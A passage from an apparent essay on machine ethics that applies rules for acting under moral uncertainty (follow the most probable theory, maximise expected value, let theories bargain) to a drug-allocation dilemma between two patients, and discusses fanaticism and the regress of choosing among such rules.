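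For such disagreements philosophers have proposed rules for acting under moral uncertainty, which treat ethical theories somewhat as a forecaster treats competing models of the weather. Return to the version of the case in which Nora would live another 30 years and Samir five. Suppose the machine gives a 60 per cent probability to the Kantian view that the two patients should have equal chances, and 40 per cent to the utilitarian view that Nora should get the drug. Three rules give it different advice:

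- **Follow the most probable theory.** The doctor should toss a coin.
- **Maximise expected moral value.** A coin toss saves 17.5 years on average, and treating Nora saves 30, so the utilitarian view favours Nora by 12.5 years. If denying Samir his chance is as bad as losing *w* years, the doctor should treat Nora when 0.4 × 12.5 is greater than 0.6 × *w*, which means when *w* is less than about 8.3.
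- **Let the theories bargain.** One possible compromise is to give the utilitarian view its way with a probability of 40 per cent and toss a coin otherwise, so that Nora's chance is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70 per cent.

A machine could act on any one of these rules. But the value of *w* isn't part of either theory, since Kantians don't measure unfairness in years of life. Somebody has to supply that value, and it is a new moral premise, like the premise that a promise is worth twelve percentage points.

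An agent who maximises expected value can also end up following an unlikely theory because the stakes would be enormous if that theory were true. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord have shown that in choices about very large populations, such an agent tends to choose the option with the most total welfare, or something close to it, even if the agent thinks the theory that recommends it is probably false. An agent who doubted the repugnant conclusion could therefore act as though it were true.

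People also disagree about which rule for handling uncertainty is right, so a careful machine might look for a further rule for choosing among those rules, and then another for choosing among the further ones. If it waited to justify every level before acting, it would never act. This is perhaps the most plausible way Corabi's paralysis could arise. A more thorough thinker may be more prone to it than a tired doctor.

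The machine can escape by adopting some rule without a complete justification, as people do all the time. It has good reason to, because doing nothing is also an option and can be compared with the others. Every theory that the doctor takes seriously ranks saving one patient above letting both die. The machine could tell her to toss the coin on that basis alone, before working out whether she would be wronging the patient who lost.
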